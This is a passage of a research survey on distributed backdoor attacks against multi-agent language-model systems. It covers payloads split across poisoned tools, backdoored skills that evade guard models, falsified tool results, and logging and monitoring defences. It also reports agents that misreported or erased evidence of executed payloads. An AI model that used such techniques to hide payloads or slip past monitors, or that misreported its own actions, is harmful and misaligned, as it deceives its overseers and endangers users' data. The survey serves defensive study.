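| Gemma 4 26B | 72.1% | 80.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 62.3% | 70.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 51.5% | 19.0% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.1% | 5.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.5% | 7.0% | 22.0% |
| All five models | 43.6% | 36.3% | 51.2% |

The two largest models had the highest overall success, but Qwen3 4B, one of the smallest, had the highest success of any model with the weather, news and geography tools. It failed about four times in five with the database. A company could not infer its exposure from the model alone, because the same model may reliably call one set of tools and not another.

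The 43.6% figure and the original 95% or more could both be correct, because the studies differed in several ways. Zhu and colleagues used larger models and forced the crucial tool call. Fernandez Arias and colleagues gave the agents identical instructions in clean and attacked runs, so the attacked runs did not push agents any harder towards the poisoned tools. The studies also used different tasks and tools. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes to the gap is unknown.

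The denominators differ too. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues divide successes by all the attacked tasks they evaluated. Fernandez Arias and colleagues divide by runs that received at least one fragment, which excludes attacked runs in which the agents never called a poisoned tool. This probably makes only a small difference. If half of the 2,082 runs were attacked, about 60 attacked runs received no fragment, and counting them would lower the success rate from 43.6% to roughly 41%.

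### Why one missing fragment matters so much

An attack that needs every fragment is less reliable than any of the tool calls it depends on. If an agent system makes each of four required calls 90% of the time, and the calls are independent, all four happen in

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

of runs. At 80% each, the figure is only 41%. A system can therefore seem quite dependable call by call and still ruin the attack more often than not.

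The same calculation can be reversed to estimate reliability per call from the success rate. If missing calls were the only cause of failure and the calls were independent, the 43.6% success rate would correspond to about 81% reliability per call. Gemma 4 26B's 72.1% success rate would correspond to 92%, and Qwen2.5 7B's 14.5% to 62%. The gap between the two models' success rates may therefore come from a much smaller difference in how reliably the agents call their tools.

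Real calls are unlikely to be fully independent. If the manager misunderstands the task, several sub-agents may skip their tools in the same run. At the same per-call success rate, grouping failures this way leaves more runs in which every call succeeds. If four calls with an 80% success rate always succeed or fail together, the attack succeeds 80% of the time instead of 41%. Fernandez Arias and colleagues do not break down the 553 failures by cause, so the per-call figures above are only illustrations.

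The attacker can improve the odds by using fewer fragments, but each fragment then has to contain more of the program. A defender who keeps out any one fragment stops the assembler from executing anything.

### Splitting a payload inside one agent

An attacker can also split a payload into pieces when only one agent is involved. *SkillTrojan* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hides encrypted fragments of a payload in an agent skill. When a user's query contains a trigger phrase, the skill's scripts do their normal work and each add a fragment to their output. Another script in the same package, disguised as a check on the result, collects the fragments, rebuilds the payload and executes it before the run ends.

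In Feng and colleagues' main test, agents answered questions about a database of electronic health records, and the attack was split into three fragments. Across nine models, it succeeded on 26.7% (Qwen3-VL-235B) to 97.2% (GPT-5.2) of the queries that contained the trigger. The researchers argue that a more capable model mostly helps the attack because it is more likely to finish the whole chain of tool calls. The comparison between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mini (54.3%) supports this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits less well. It answered slightly more clean queries correctly than GPT-5.2, yet the attack succeeded on only 64.2% of its triggered queries.

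Feng and colleagues also varied the number of fragments with GPT-4o mini and found that three worked best. They say larger fragments made the agent more likely to skip a step or rewrite a tool's output, while more fragments gave it more chances to miss one. This is the same problem as in the multi-agent attack, although here a single agent makes all the calls.

Spreading the fragments over several agents mainly makes the attack harder to see from any one agent's records. When a single agent has a compromised skill, its record contains every fragment and the call to the script that joins them. In the multi-agent attack, someone who reviews only the Projects sub-agent's record finds one fragment and no sign of the others. A log that covers all the agents largely removes this advantage. Using several agents may also give the attacker a choice of data, since each role can reach different tables.

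An attacker who splits a program across several agents depends on all of them making the right calls, and needs an assembler that can read all their memories. Splitting the program this way doesn't determine when the fragments are joined. An attacker could also join fragments from a single agent after the run, or could try to join fragments from several agents while they are still working. Waiting until the run ends helps the defender, because an alarm during the run can still prevent the program from executing.

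### Does an attacker with an assembler need fragments?

The assembler must be able to read every sub-agent's memory and execute a program. These two abilities alone seem to give the attacker most of what the fragments are supposed to deliver. The Salaries sub-agent has saved the whole salary table, so an assembler that reads its memory can copy the table. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the attack ended with data in a local file, which the assembler could have written without the tools. An attacker who wants to delete records instead can put the code for that in the assembler.

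Simpler attacks can do similar harm. Hu and colleagues point out that a malicious tool can steal an agent's memory as soon as the agent calls it. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov report that hostile content alone, such as a web page or an email attachment, can take over the communication between agents and lead them to run malicious code on the user's device. The attacker needs neither a poisoned tool nor an assembler, but this is a form of prompt injection, so it fails if the agents ignore the hostile text.

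Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Fernandez Arias and colleagues compared the full attack with an assembler working alone. Their success rates measure how often the agents collected all the fragments, so they don't show whether using the agents helped the attacker.

An attacker might still want fragments for three reasons. The best supported is concealment, since the assembler need not contain the payload. Ordinary malware already uses this idea. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, has an entry called *Obfuscated Files or Information* that describes payloads split into seemingly benign files, which reveal their function only when put together. Its entry on embedded payloads adds that hiding a payload inside another file sometimes leaves checks such as digital signatures unaffected. Checks during the run can also miss the attack, because, as *AGATE* notes, a check on an agent's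 tool calls may not see what a later process does.

Feng and colleagues provide the closest experimental evidence. They asked two safety-screening language models, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, to judge about 500 skills. The models rated 98.2% and 99.4% of the backdoored skills as safe, even though those skills included the script that rebuilds and executes the payload. When the payload was unencrypted and in one piece, the rates fell to 3.4% and 2.8%.

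The experiment removed encryption and splitting together, so it does not show that splitting was necessary. An encrypted payload in a single piece might have passed too. The experiment also did not involve human reviewers or the assembler from the multi-agent attack. A careful reviewer might well reject that assembler without seeing the payload, because a reporting script has no obvious reason to execute text from an agent's memory.

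An attacker might also use fragments because the post-run machine has no network access, so the assembler cannot download the payload. Zhu and colleagues ran their tests with outgoing connections disabled and showed that the fragments can deliver a working program under those conditions. However, they disabled the connections for safety, and it is only an inference, unsupported by any reported case, that a real attacker would choose the method for this reason. A program on an isolated machine can corrupt or delete files there, but it cannot send the salary table to anyone outside.

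Finally, the fragments can carry data out of the run. In Zhu and colleagues' design, the core fragment takes in the data that a sub-agent hands to the public tool. If the post-run software receives the agents' full memories, as in both studies, the salary table is probably there already, so an attacker wouldn't need the fragment to carry it. The fragment would help if the operator removed salary tables from the memories before passing them on but left the encrypted text alone, because it could then carry the figures past the filter. This is again only reasoning, as neither study tested filtered memories.

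## What happens when poisoned results are combined into one answer?

A poisoned tool can do harm without an assembler. It can return a false result during the run, and the manager may include that result in the answer the user reads.

### Where a wrong total can come from

In the salary example, the correct total for project Alder is 113,000, because employees 104 and 117 earn 52,000 and 61,000. Suppose an attacker wants the department head to read 68,000 instead. The attacker can make the Salaries tool return 16,000 for employee 117, so that an uncompromised manager adds the figures correctly and still reports 68,000. The attacker can also take over the manager, which is the aggregator here, and make it produce a wrong total from correct figures. Or the attacker can leave the run alone and change the total afterwards, for example in the script that turns the answer into a PDF.

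| What the attacker changes | Logged salary of employee 117 | Logged total | Total the user reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61,000 | 113,000 | 113,000 |
| The tool's result | 16,000 | 68,000 | 68,000 |
| The aggregator | 61,000 | 68,000 | 68,000 |
| The answer after the run | 61,000 | 113,000 | 68,000 |

Even if the log is complete and unedited, a false tool result is hard to find in it because the entries are all consistent with each other. A reviewer has to compare the logged salary with the database. A compromised aggregator is easier to catch in this example, since anyone can redo the sum from the logged reports. It would be much harder to catch if the answer were a written summary that left out an important warning. If the attacker changes the answer after the run, the log records a correct run, and a reviewer has to compare the logged answer with the document the department head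 received.

Fernandez Arias and colleagues exclude a compromised manager from their threat model and label a run unsafe only if the payload executes. A run in which a tool falsified a salary but delivered no payload would count as safe, so their detection results don't measure how well false answers are detected.

### When a manager writes the answer

A manager that summarizes the reports has no fixed rule for handling false ones. It may flag 16,000 as oddly low, but 58,000 looks plausible, and there is no second report to compare it with.

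Yan and colleagues tested how well such systems cope with false tool results, at most three per run. They tried their attack, Evo-Attacker, on flat systems, chains and hierarchies, with six sets of coding, research and web tasks, and compared it with four earlier attacks. The agents ran on Qwen3-14B. The table gives the average drop in benchmark score, in points. These are simple averages over tasks that are scored differently, so small differences mean little.

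| Attack | Flat | Chain | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo-Attacker | 23.2 | 24.1 | 20.2 |
| Prompt Infection | 12.4 | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Forced Output | 11.9 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| Web Fraud | 9.3 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| InjecAgent | 9.2 | 9.4 | 6.9 |

Yan and colleagues think hierarchies filter out obvious changes as messages pass through several agents. The averages support this for Prompt Infection, which did about a third as much damage in a hierarchy as in a flat system. But Evo-Attacker, which fits its changes to the task, kept almost nine tenths of its effect. A manager seems to protect somewhat against clumsy false results but very little against plausible ones.

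The paper reports drops in score instead of an attack success rate. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the hierarchical system's score fell from 71.9 to 46.5. If the attack never turned a failure into a success, it made the system fail about 35% of the problems it would otherwise have solved. The drop also depended on the model behind the agents. With four other models, it ranged from 16.2 points (GPT-4o mini on research tasks) to 45.3 (Ministral-3-8B on a shopping task). None of these is a current frontier model.

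All these figures count any failure as a win for the attacker. Making a program fail is probably easier than making a manager report a specific false total, so the results may overstate the risk of an attacker choosing the false answer that gets reported.

### How far one false report spreads

*HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a change to one agent alters the work of the others, whereas a benchmark score measures only the end result. The researchers built a simulated finance system in which seven specialist agents handle matters such as risk, fraud and compliance. The system then applies a fixed rule to approve or reject the request, and rejects it if a required specialist objects.

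They ran each query twice from the same database state, once clean and once with an attack. They then scored how far each agent's output had moved between the two runs, averaging a rule-based score and two scores from AI models. Local harm is the total for the agents the attacker targeted, and global harm is the total for all agents that took part. Harm amplification is

HA = global harm / local harm.

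If the targeted agent's score is 0.2 and the total is 0.8, amplification is 4, and three quarters of the change occurred in agents the attacker did not target. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini without a defence.

| What the attacker changes | Attack success | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 58.0% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.91 |
| Several specialists | 68.7% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.47 |
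| Context the agents share | 70.7% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.64 |
| Later or repeated requests | 60.4% | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.49 |

(The amplification figures are averages over scenarios, so they differ slightly from the ratio of the two columns beside them.)

An attack on one specialist has by far the highest amplification but the lowest global harm. Its ratio is high mainly because local harm is so small. Amplification can't fall below 1, because global harm includes local harm. The formula also doesn't subtract ordinary variation. Two clean runs of the same query would rarely produce identical text, and any difference in an untargeted agent raises the ratio. So the ratio of 3.91 is good evidence that one agent's false output affects others, but a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is.

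In calculating the attack success rate, Rahman and colleagues count a success when the attack activates, no defence blocks it and the system completes the task with a valid response. An attack can therefore count as a success even if the system did not send money to the wrong account.

The attack's success rate varied with the specialist the attacker chose. Lowering a risk rating succeeded in 88% of attacked queries, compared with 44% for changing a stock price and 42% for redirecting a transfer. Later agents use the risk rating as evidence for their own decisions, so a falsely low one can remove the objection that would have stopped the request.

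Rahman and colleagues also tested a guard that checks whether each specialist's report matches its task and its tool results. The guard cut attack success from 70.7% to 4.7% when the shared context was corrupted, but the share of harmless queries that went through fell from 97.3% to 67.3%. Their study excludes malicious tools, which this guard would have trouble detecting, because a sub-agent that faithfully repeats a false salary from a tool produces a report that matches the tool result.

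### Majority voting and the Byzantine bound

When several agents answer the same question, the aggregator can compare their answers. With five voters and a trusted program that counts the votes, the correct answer wins if at least three voters are honest and correct. More generally, a trusted counter can tolerate *f* bad voters if there are at least 2*f* + 1 voters.

The requirement is stricter when there is no trusted counter and the voters have to reach agreement by exchanging messages. A faulty voter can then tell one colleague 61,000 and another 16,000. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Their bound is

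*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1,

where *n* is the number of participants and *f* is the largest number that may be faulty. Four participants can tolerate one traitor, and seven can tolerate two. The bound applies when messages arrive reliably and within a known time, the recipient knows who sent each one, and participants cannot sign messages in a way that lets others prove what they said. With unforgeable signatures and the same timing guarantees, fewer honest participants are enough.

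The bound guarantees that honest participants agree, but they can still agree on something false. If the same tool gives every honest voter the starting value 16,000, they will correctly follow the protocol and agree on 16,000. Language-model agents can also make mistakes without any attacker, and agents built on the same model may make the same ones.

The bound holds for any *f* faulty participants, however they became faulty, so it does not require faults to be independent. Independence matters when estimating how likely it is that more than *f* participants will be faulty, and shared tools can make that estimate badly wrong.

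### Five voters and one shared tool

Suppose an attacker compromises each of five voters independently with probability 10%. The chance of controlling at least three is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

Now suppose three of the five voters get their figures from one tool, which the attacker compromises with probability 10%. Whenever that happens, the attacker has a majority, so the chance of an attacker majority is at least 10%. If the attacker can also compromise each voter separately, as before, that chance rises to about 10.8%.

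Adding voters does not necessarily help. With nine independent voters, the chance of a compromised majority is only about 0.09%, but if five of the nine use the same tool, the chance is at least 10% again. A shared tool can raise the risk even when only a minority of voters use it. If two of five voters share a tool and the other three are independent, the chance is about 2.8%, roughly three times the figure for five independent voters.

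Voters can also lose their independence by talking to each other first. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, model this with an equation from social science. In a simplified form, an agent's belief in the next round is

*b*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = γᵢ*s*ᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) × (weighted average of the other agents' beliefs at *t*),

where *s*ᵢ is the agent's initial belief and γᵢ is its stubbornness, from 0 to 1. Take five agents who all listen equally to each other. One attacker is certain of a false answer and never changes its mind, while the others start out certain that it is false. If the honest agents have a stubbornness of 0, they eventually adopt the attacker's belief completely. At 0.2 they end up halfway, and at 0.5 their belief in the false answer settles at 20%. Abedini and colleagues found that the full model closely matched how real language-model agents changed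 their opinions. They also point out that very stubborn agents have trouble reaching agreement at all.

Voting gives no protection against a distributed backdoor, because the tools return correct figures along with the fragments. It could also make the attack more reliable. If each attempt at a call succeeds 80% of the time, one agent making the four required calls has a 41% chance of collecting all four fragments. If two agents independently attempt each call, the chance rises to about 85%.

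### What a judging model can check

A judging model reads the proposed answers and scores them or picks one. This works best when the answer can be checked from the question itself, as in mathematics. If one agent reports a salary of 16,000 and another reports 61,000, the judge cannot determine which is right without another way to get the data. A second query through the same poisoned tool would return the same false figure.

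Some systems use each agent's confidence when combining answers. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that a confidence-weighted voting method performed well with 85.7% of the agents faulty, or six in every seven. Simply counting votes could not achieve this, so the result depends on the confidence scores separating good answers from bad ones. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) criticizes this method for relying on faulty agents to report their confidence honestly. Its own method has the receiving agent judge confidence instead. Neither approach would help much against a poisoned salary tool, because an honest sub-agent has good reason to be confident in what the database appears to have returned.

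### Attackers who first earn trust

Trust-weighted aggregation gives more influence to agents with a good record. If agent *i* proposes answer *y*ᵢ and has weight *w*ᵢ, the system chooses the answer *a* with the largest

Σ *w*ᵢ × [*y*ᵢ = *a*],

where the bracket equals 1 if the agent proposed *a* and 0 otherwise. This can be worse than a simple majority if the attacker has a good record. Three attackers can outvote seven honest agents if each has more than 7/3 of an honest agent's weight.

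Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attacker in *MiniRep*. Three of ten agents behaved honestly for the first 30 of 100 tasks. After that, all three attacked in one version of the test, and only some of them did in the other. MiniRep combines each agent's record with a check of its current answer, so a good reputation is not enough to get a bad answer accepted.

On programming tasks, MiniRep beat the best of seven other methods in five of eight such tests, tied in two and lost one. The gains were only one to three tasks out of 100, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. The other methods already scored 78% to 82%, close to their results without an attack. One likely reason is that every method also ran the proposed programs on examples included in the task, a check that isn't available for a false salary.

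MiniRep did better on mathematics, averaging 61.95% across all the attacks, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative. However, its lead was almost as large without an attack (66.75% against 59.25%), so most of the gain seems to come from choosing better answers generally. Zhang and colleagues also trained MiniRep's detection models on attacks that included the two in which agents first earn trust, so these tests don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar strategy of this kind.

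Other studies offer less evidence. Jamshidi (2026), in *SGTO-MAS*, updates an agent's trust after each round with

*T*(*t* + 1) = λ*T*(*t*) + (1 − λ)(*S*(*t*) − *R*(*t*)),

where *S* measures compliance with the rules, *R* measures risky behaviour and λ controls how slowly trust changes. If λ is 0.9 (an invented value) and an agent's trust is 0.9, seven consecutive rounds with *S* − *R* = 0 are needed to reduce it by half. An attacker who needs one false answer has finished long before then. Jamshidi tested 250 harmless and 250 adversarial queries, but the attack categories do not include an agent that behaves well first. The paper reports a correlation of 0.98 between trust and decision score, which is weak evidence that trust helps, because trust is part of the formula for the score.

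*DynaTrust* (2026) is designed for sleeper agents, which behave normally until they activate. Trust in an agent rises slowly and falls sharply after confirmed unsafe behaviour. This limits repeated attacks, but a person or system must recognise the first one. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) also includes a sleeper agent in its tests, and uses trust to limit what an agent may do. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) proposes separate trust for each skill, which should make it harder for an agent to earn a reputation on easy tasks and use it on important ones.

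All these methods assign trust to agents, and an attacker who poisons a tool can exploit this. The Salaries sub-agent may have reported correctly for months because its tool returned correct figures. If an attacker then takes over the tool's supplier, the sub-agent passes on false salaries, and the system trusts them because of the sub-agent's good record. Lowering trust in the sub-agent afterwards penalizes the wrong component, and any other agent that uses the tool keeps its influence on the combined answer.

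MiniRep partly addresses shared dependence by limiting the combined weight of agents built on the same model, so three equally weighted copies count for only 1.11 times as much as one. But Zhang and colleagues group agents only by model, so three different models that repeat one tool's false figure would still count as independent support. Applying the same limit to agents that share a tool would address the five-voter problem more directly.

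## What does a central log show, and what does it miss?

To trace a false salary back to the tool that returned it, an operator needs a record of the run. In the threat model of Fernandez Arias and colleagues, that record is a central log, a single event stream containing every thought, action and observation of the manager and the sub-agents as the run unfolds. For the salary query, the log would cover some events and leave out others:

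| Event | In the central log? |
|---|---|
| The Salaries sub-agent writes that it needs annual pay | Yes, as a thought |
| The sub-agent sends a query to its tool | Yes, as an action |
| The wrapper returns a table, with anything it has added | Yes, as an observation |
| The database returns its rows to the wrapper | No |
| The wrapper sends a copy of the table to another computer | No |
| A tool changes a file on the company's machine | Only if the tool's output mentions it |
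| The assembler reads the agents' memories and executes the payload | No |

In the third row, the defender has an advantage. A fragment has to be part of an observation to get into a sub-agent's memory, so a log that receives the same text also contains the fragment, but the log doesn't label it as a fragment. Fernandez Arias and colleagues separately noted when each fragment arrived and whether the payload ran. They kept those notes from the detectors, and a company under a real attack would not have them.

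Logged thoughts are text that a model wrote, and an agent's account of a run can be wrong. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) compares agents' final reports with independent records of the machine's activity. In module shadowing, a planted file runs in place of a genuine software module with the same name. Of the 13 reports that mentioned the security problem, 3 denied that the payload had run, although the independent records showed 2, 6 and 19 executions in those trials. Inspecting the disk afterwards was also unreliable, because in one trial the agent deleted the file the payload had left, and in another the agent overwrote it with a summary of its task.

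An operator can record such effects in the operating system. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a monitor that does this and tries to match the system's activity with what the agent meant to do. This is difficult because one intention, such as fixing a bug in a login module, can lead an agent to open many files, run a compiler and start a series of tests. The monitor has to determine whether all of these actions belong to the task, while unrelated programs on the same machine also produce events.

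The code inside the tools is harder to cover. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes storing a hash of each tool wrapper with every event. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data changes. It would show whether the Salaries wrapper had changed since last quarter, but not whether the original was already compromised, and it would not cover software on a supplier's server. The recorder also deliberately omits the agents' reasoning, partly because some model providers may forbid customers to log it. An operator bound by such terms could not keep the full log that Fernandez Arias and colleagues assume.

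### The order of events when agents work at the same time

The sub-agents in Fernandez Arias and colleagues' system run concurrently, but the log puts their steps in a single sequence. Suppose the pay table is entry 7 and the list of projects is entry 8. The pay table cannot have influenced the Projects sub-agent's query, because that sub-agent never saw it. The list may also have arrived before the table but been sent to the log later. If three sub-agents take four steps each, there are 34,650 ways to interleave the steps while keeping each sub-agent's own steps in order.

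Bindschaedler and colleagues have a single writer number every event and, optionally, tag those that ran at the same time. A reader can then distinguish the order in which the recorder received events from the order in which one event led to another. When one agent delegates work to another, the entry also points back to the request that caused it. An investigator who wants to know what the manager agent had read before it wrote its answer needs these links more than exact times.

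The order of log entries also affects a prefix detector, which scores the part of the run logged so far. The first eight entries may contain two fragments if the Salaries tool responds quickly and only one if it responds slowly. The alarm could therefore come earlier or later for reasons unrelated to the attack.

### Who writes the record

If a poisoned wrapper reports its own output to the log, the record can be false from the start, without any later tampering. The wrapper could return 16,000 to the sub-agent and report 61,000 to the log, or report only the genuine rows and leave out the fragment it added. To prevent this, the component that receives the wrapper's output has to write the log entry, using exactly the text that goes into the sub-agent's memory. The log then matches what the sub-agent read, although that text may still be false.

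That component is usually the harness, the code that runs the agent, calls its tools and records what happened. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and the other three kept just an append-only log that the software itself wrote. A language model did the audit, but a second model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that passed.

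Records can be incomplete even without an attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, these rejections left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs, yet each record looked complete.

Dai and colleagues found the gaps because they kept a second record outside the harness. It logged the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. They compared the two records, treating anything found only in the second as an omission by the harness and anything found only in the harness's record as an invention or a change. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, although it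 found real gaps in 15 of them. These results assume that the harness cannot write to the second record or reach the model by another route.

One of their experiments closely resembles a poisoned wrapper. A small program changed the output of a failed software test to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false pass. The comparison still detected the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed, because the operating system had recorded the test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded.

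A false salary would not change an exit code, so the operator would still need the database's own record to catch it. Comparing that record with the wrapper's output would also expose an added fragment. *Notarized Agents* (2026) similarly proposes that outside services write receipts for the requests they receive from agents. This does not help if the attacker runs the service, since its receipts can be false too. An empty set of receipts also does not prove that an agent did nothing, because the agent may have acted without calling a service that issues them.

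### What a hash chain proves

A hash chain makes it harder to change a log after the fact. If *e*ₜ is the entry at step *t*, the log stores

*h*ₜ = H(*h*ₜ₋₁ || *e*ₜ),

where || means joining the two pieces of data and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The function is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output. Each value depends on the current entry and, through the previous value, on every earlier one. The chain needs a fixed starting value, *h*₀. The verifier in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recomputes the chain from that point and reports the first entry that does not match.

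Suppose entry 3 records a salary of 61,000 and an attacker later changes it to 16,000. The stored *h*₃ no longer matches the entry. If the attacker replaces *h*₃ as well, *h*₄ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. An attacker who can write to the whole log can recompute every hash so that they all match. Only a copy of the last hash, kept somewhere the attacker cannot reach, would expose the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026) and *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describe access controls for agents and robots, recommend storing the latest hash externally for this reason.

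The end of the log is the weakest part. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited or deleted one entry at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, the hash chain alone revealed nine of the ten changes. It missed the change to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. Their simulated attacker did not recompute the later hashes, so the 90% detection rate doesn't show how well the chain would work against an attacker who did. In their tests, adding a separate commitment to each batch of events also revealed the change to the last entry. Detecting two conflicting versions of the log, each internally consistent, required a hash published outside the system.

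Secret keys can also help protect a log. *EmLog* (2017) describes a scheme by Schneier and Kelsey in which the logging device authenticates each entry with a key and then irreversibly changes the key, so someone who steals the current key cannot forge earlier entries. But *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) points out that this protection, called forward integrity, does not stop an attacker from deleting entries from the end of the log. Later schemes add a code that covers the whole file. *EmLog* reports that attacks on some of these schemes recovered the keys and allowed forgery. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) claims that its newer design fully prevents attackers from cutting off entries.

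None of these methods ensures that an entry was accurate when it was written or that every event was logged. If the wrapper returned 16,000 instead of the correct figure, the chain protects 16,000. If an event never reached the log, the chain joins the entries on either side and shows no gap. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness leave out a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their design goals, and they warn that entries written after an attacker takes over the machine cannot be trusted.

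Append-only storage prevents the writer from replacing or deleting existing entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. For disputes between companies, they propose publishing hashes on a blockchain so that neither side has to trust the other's server. In their tests, the extra work took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

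How often the system sends a hash elsewhere matters more for a short run. If it sends one hash per batch of 100 events and logs one event per second, an attacker could have 100 seconds to rewrite recent entries. Runs in Fernandez Arias and colleagues' study averaged 14 steps, so a whole run could finish before the first batch closed. *AuthGuard-R* suggests publishing a hash after every privileged action in high-risk systems. For the salary query, the operator would at least want a hash published before any post-run software starts.

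If an agent queries a salary table, a permanent log of its observations keeps a copy of everyone's pay. The system in *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive contents and can erase them later without breaking the log's chain, because the chain covers hashes of the contents. After erasure, the company can still prove that a query took place, but an investigator can no longer read the salary table or search it for a fragment.

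### When a language model reads the log

Few people would read every thought and observation in the log, so an operator may use a language model to look for attacks. But the log contains the tools' output word for word, including whatever an attacker put there. For example, an observation could include a false statement that the security team has approved the run. A hash chain would prove only that the statement had not changed since it entered the log. The monitoring model is as vulnerable to injected instructions as the agents are, so it should treat every entry as evidence and never as an instruction. Even if the model follows no injected instructions, a false statement may still mislead it.

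Dai and colleagues asked three language models to read records and say whether anyone had altered them. The table shows how often each model said a record had been altered.

| Reader | Altered records | Unaltered records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human majority (three readers per record) | 37% | 10% |

The researchers had chosen alterations that were hard to spot, so cruder tampering might be easier to catch. The models also overestimated how often something other than the agent's own words supported their citations, by 18 to 55 percentage points. In the experiment with the falsified software test, the false line misled a model that received the second record, but the mechanical comparison caught it.

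In *SentinelAgent*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a monitor of this kind. They assume an attacker can control users' prompts and influence messages between agents, but cannot compromise the monitor or the infrastructure it runs on. The monitor has privileged access to the system's traces and state. It turns the trace into a graph, with agents and tools as points and messages and tool calls as arrows between them. Language models then judge whether each agent and message looks normal, and the monitor compares the route through the graph with a library of known attack routes. It can raise an alert or intervene in the run.

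One test used Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose multi-agent system. A text file contained a fake error message saying that the only way to read the file was to run it as a program. The agent that runs code warned that this might be unsafe, but the user approved it, and the program uploaded a private file to another computer. SentinelAgent traced the chain from the request to the upload. In the other test, on an email assistant, the attacks followed the same route as normal work, so the monitor also had to examine the messages' contents.

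He and colleagues report only these two case studies, with no detection or false-alarm rates. They acknowledge that the monitor's own language model may be vulnerable to adversarial input. The traces can also be false even when access to them is trusted. The graph would probably look normal under a distributed backdoor, because the agents behave normally, so the monitor would have to notice the added text itself.

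### A limit on every detector

Even a perfect reader can use only what is in front of it. Call the data that a detector receives its view, which might be one observation, one sub-agent's record or the whole log. Let *A*(*x*) be the probability of seeing data *x* in an attacked run, and *B*(*x*) the probability of seeing it in a benign run. The detector raises an alarm on *x* with probability φ(*x*), which lies between 0 and 1. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked runs it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign runs it flags:

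TPR = Σ φ(*x*)*A*(*x*) and FPR = Σ φ(*x*)*B*(*x*).

Subtracting one from the other gives

TPR − FPR = Σ φ(*x*)(*A*(*x*) − *B*(*x*)).

To make this sum as large as possible, the detector should always raise an alarm when *A*(*x*) is larger than *B*(*x*), and never when it is smaller. The result is the sum of all the positive differences, which is called the total variation distance between *A* and *B*. Because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the positive and negative differences cancel out, so the distance is also half the sum of all the differences without their signs:

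TPR − FPR ≤ TV(*A*, *B*) = ½ Σ |*A*(*x*) − *B*(*x*)|.

If the distance is 0.1, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 11% of attacks. Changing what the detector observes can raise that limit, but more training data or a larger model cannot. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) applies the bound to distributed backdoors and concludes that what the detector observes matters more than the choice of classifier, because no classifier can use a difference that is missing from its input.

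For example, suppose we take one bit from the Projects sub-agent's record and one from the Salaries sub-agent's, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. In benign runs the two bits are independent, and in attacked runs they are always equal.

| Projects bit, Salaries bit | Benign runs | Attacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Someone who sees only the Projects bit finds a 1 half the time in both kinds of run. The distance is zero, so that bit alone can't distinguish an attack from a benign run. The same is true of the Salaries bit. For the pair, the probabilities in each row differ by 1/4, so the distance is ½ × (1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 1/2. The best detector raises an alarm whenever the bits are equal. It catches every attack but also flags half of the benign runs.

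Checking both bits separately with the same rule does not achieve this. A system that raises an alarm if either bit is 1 catches half of the attacks but also raises an alarm on three quarters of the benign runs. Hu and Wang give a general limit for systems that check each fragment separately and raise an alarm if any check does. The share of attacks caught cannot exceed the sum of the separate false-positive rates plus the sum of the separate distances. With four fragments, each with a 1% false-positive rate and a distance of 0.02, the system can catch at most 12% of attacks. The limit does not apply to a detector that examines the fragments together.

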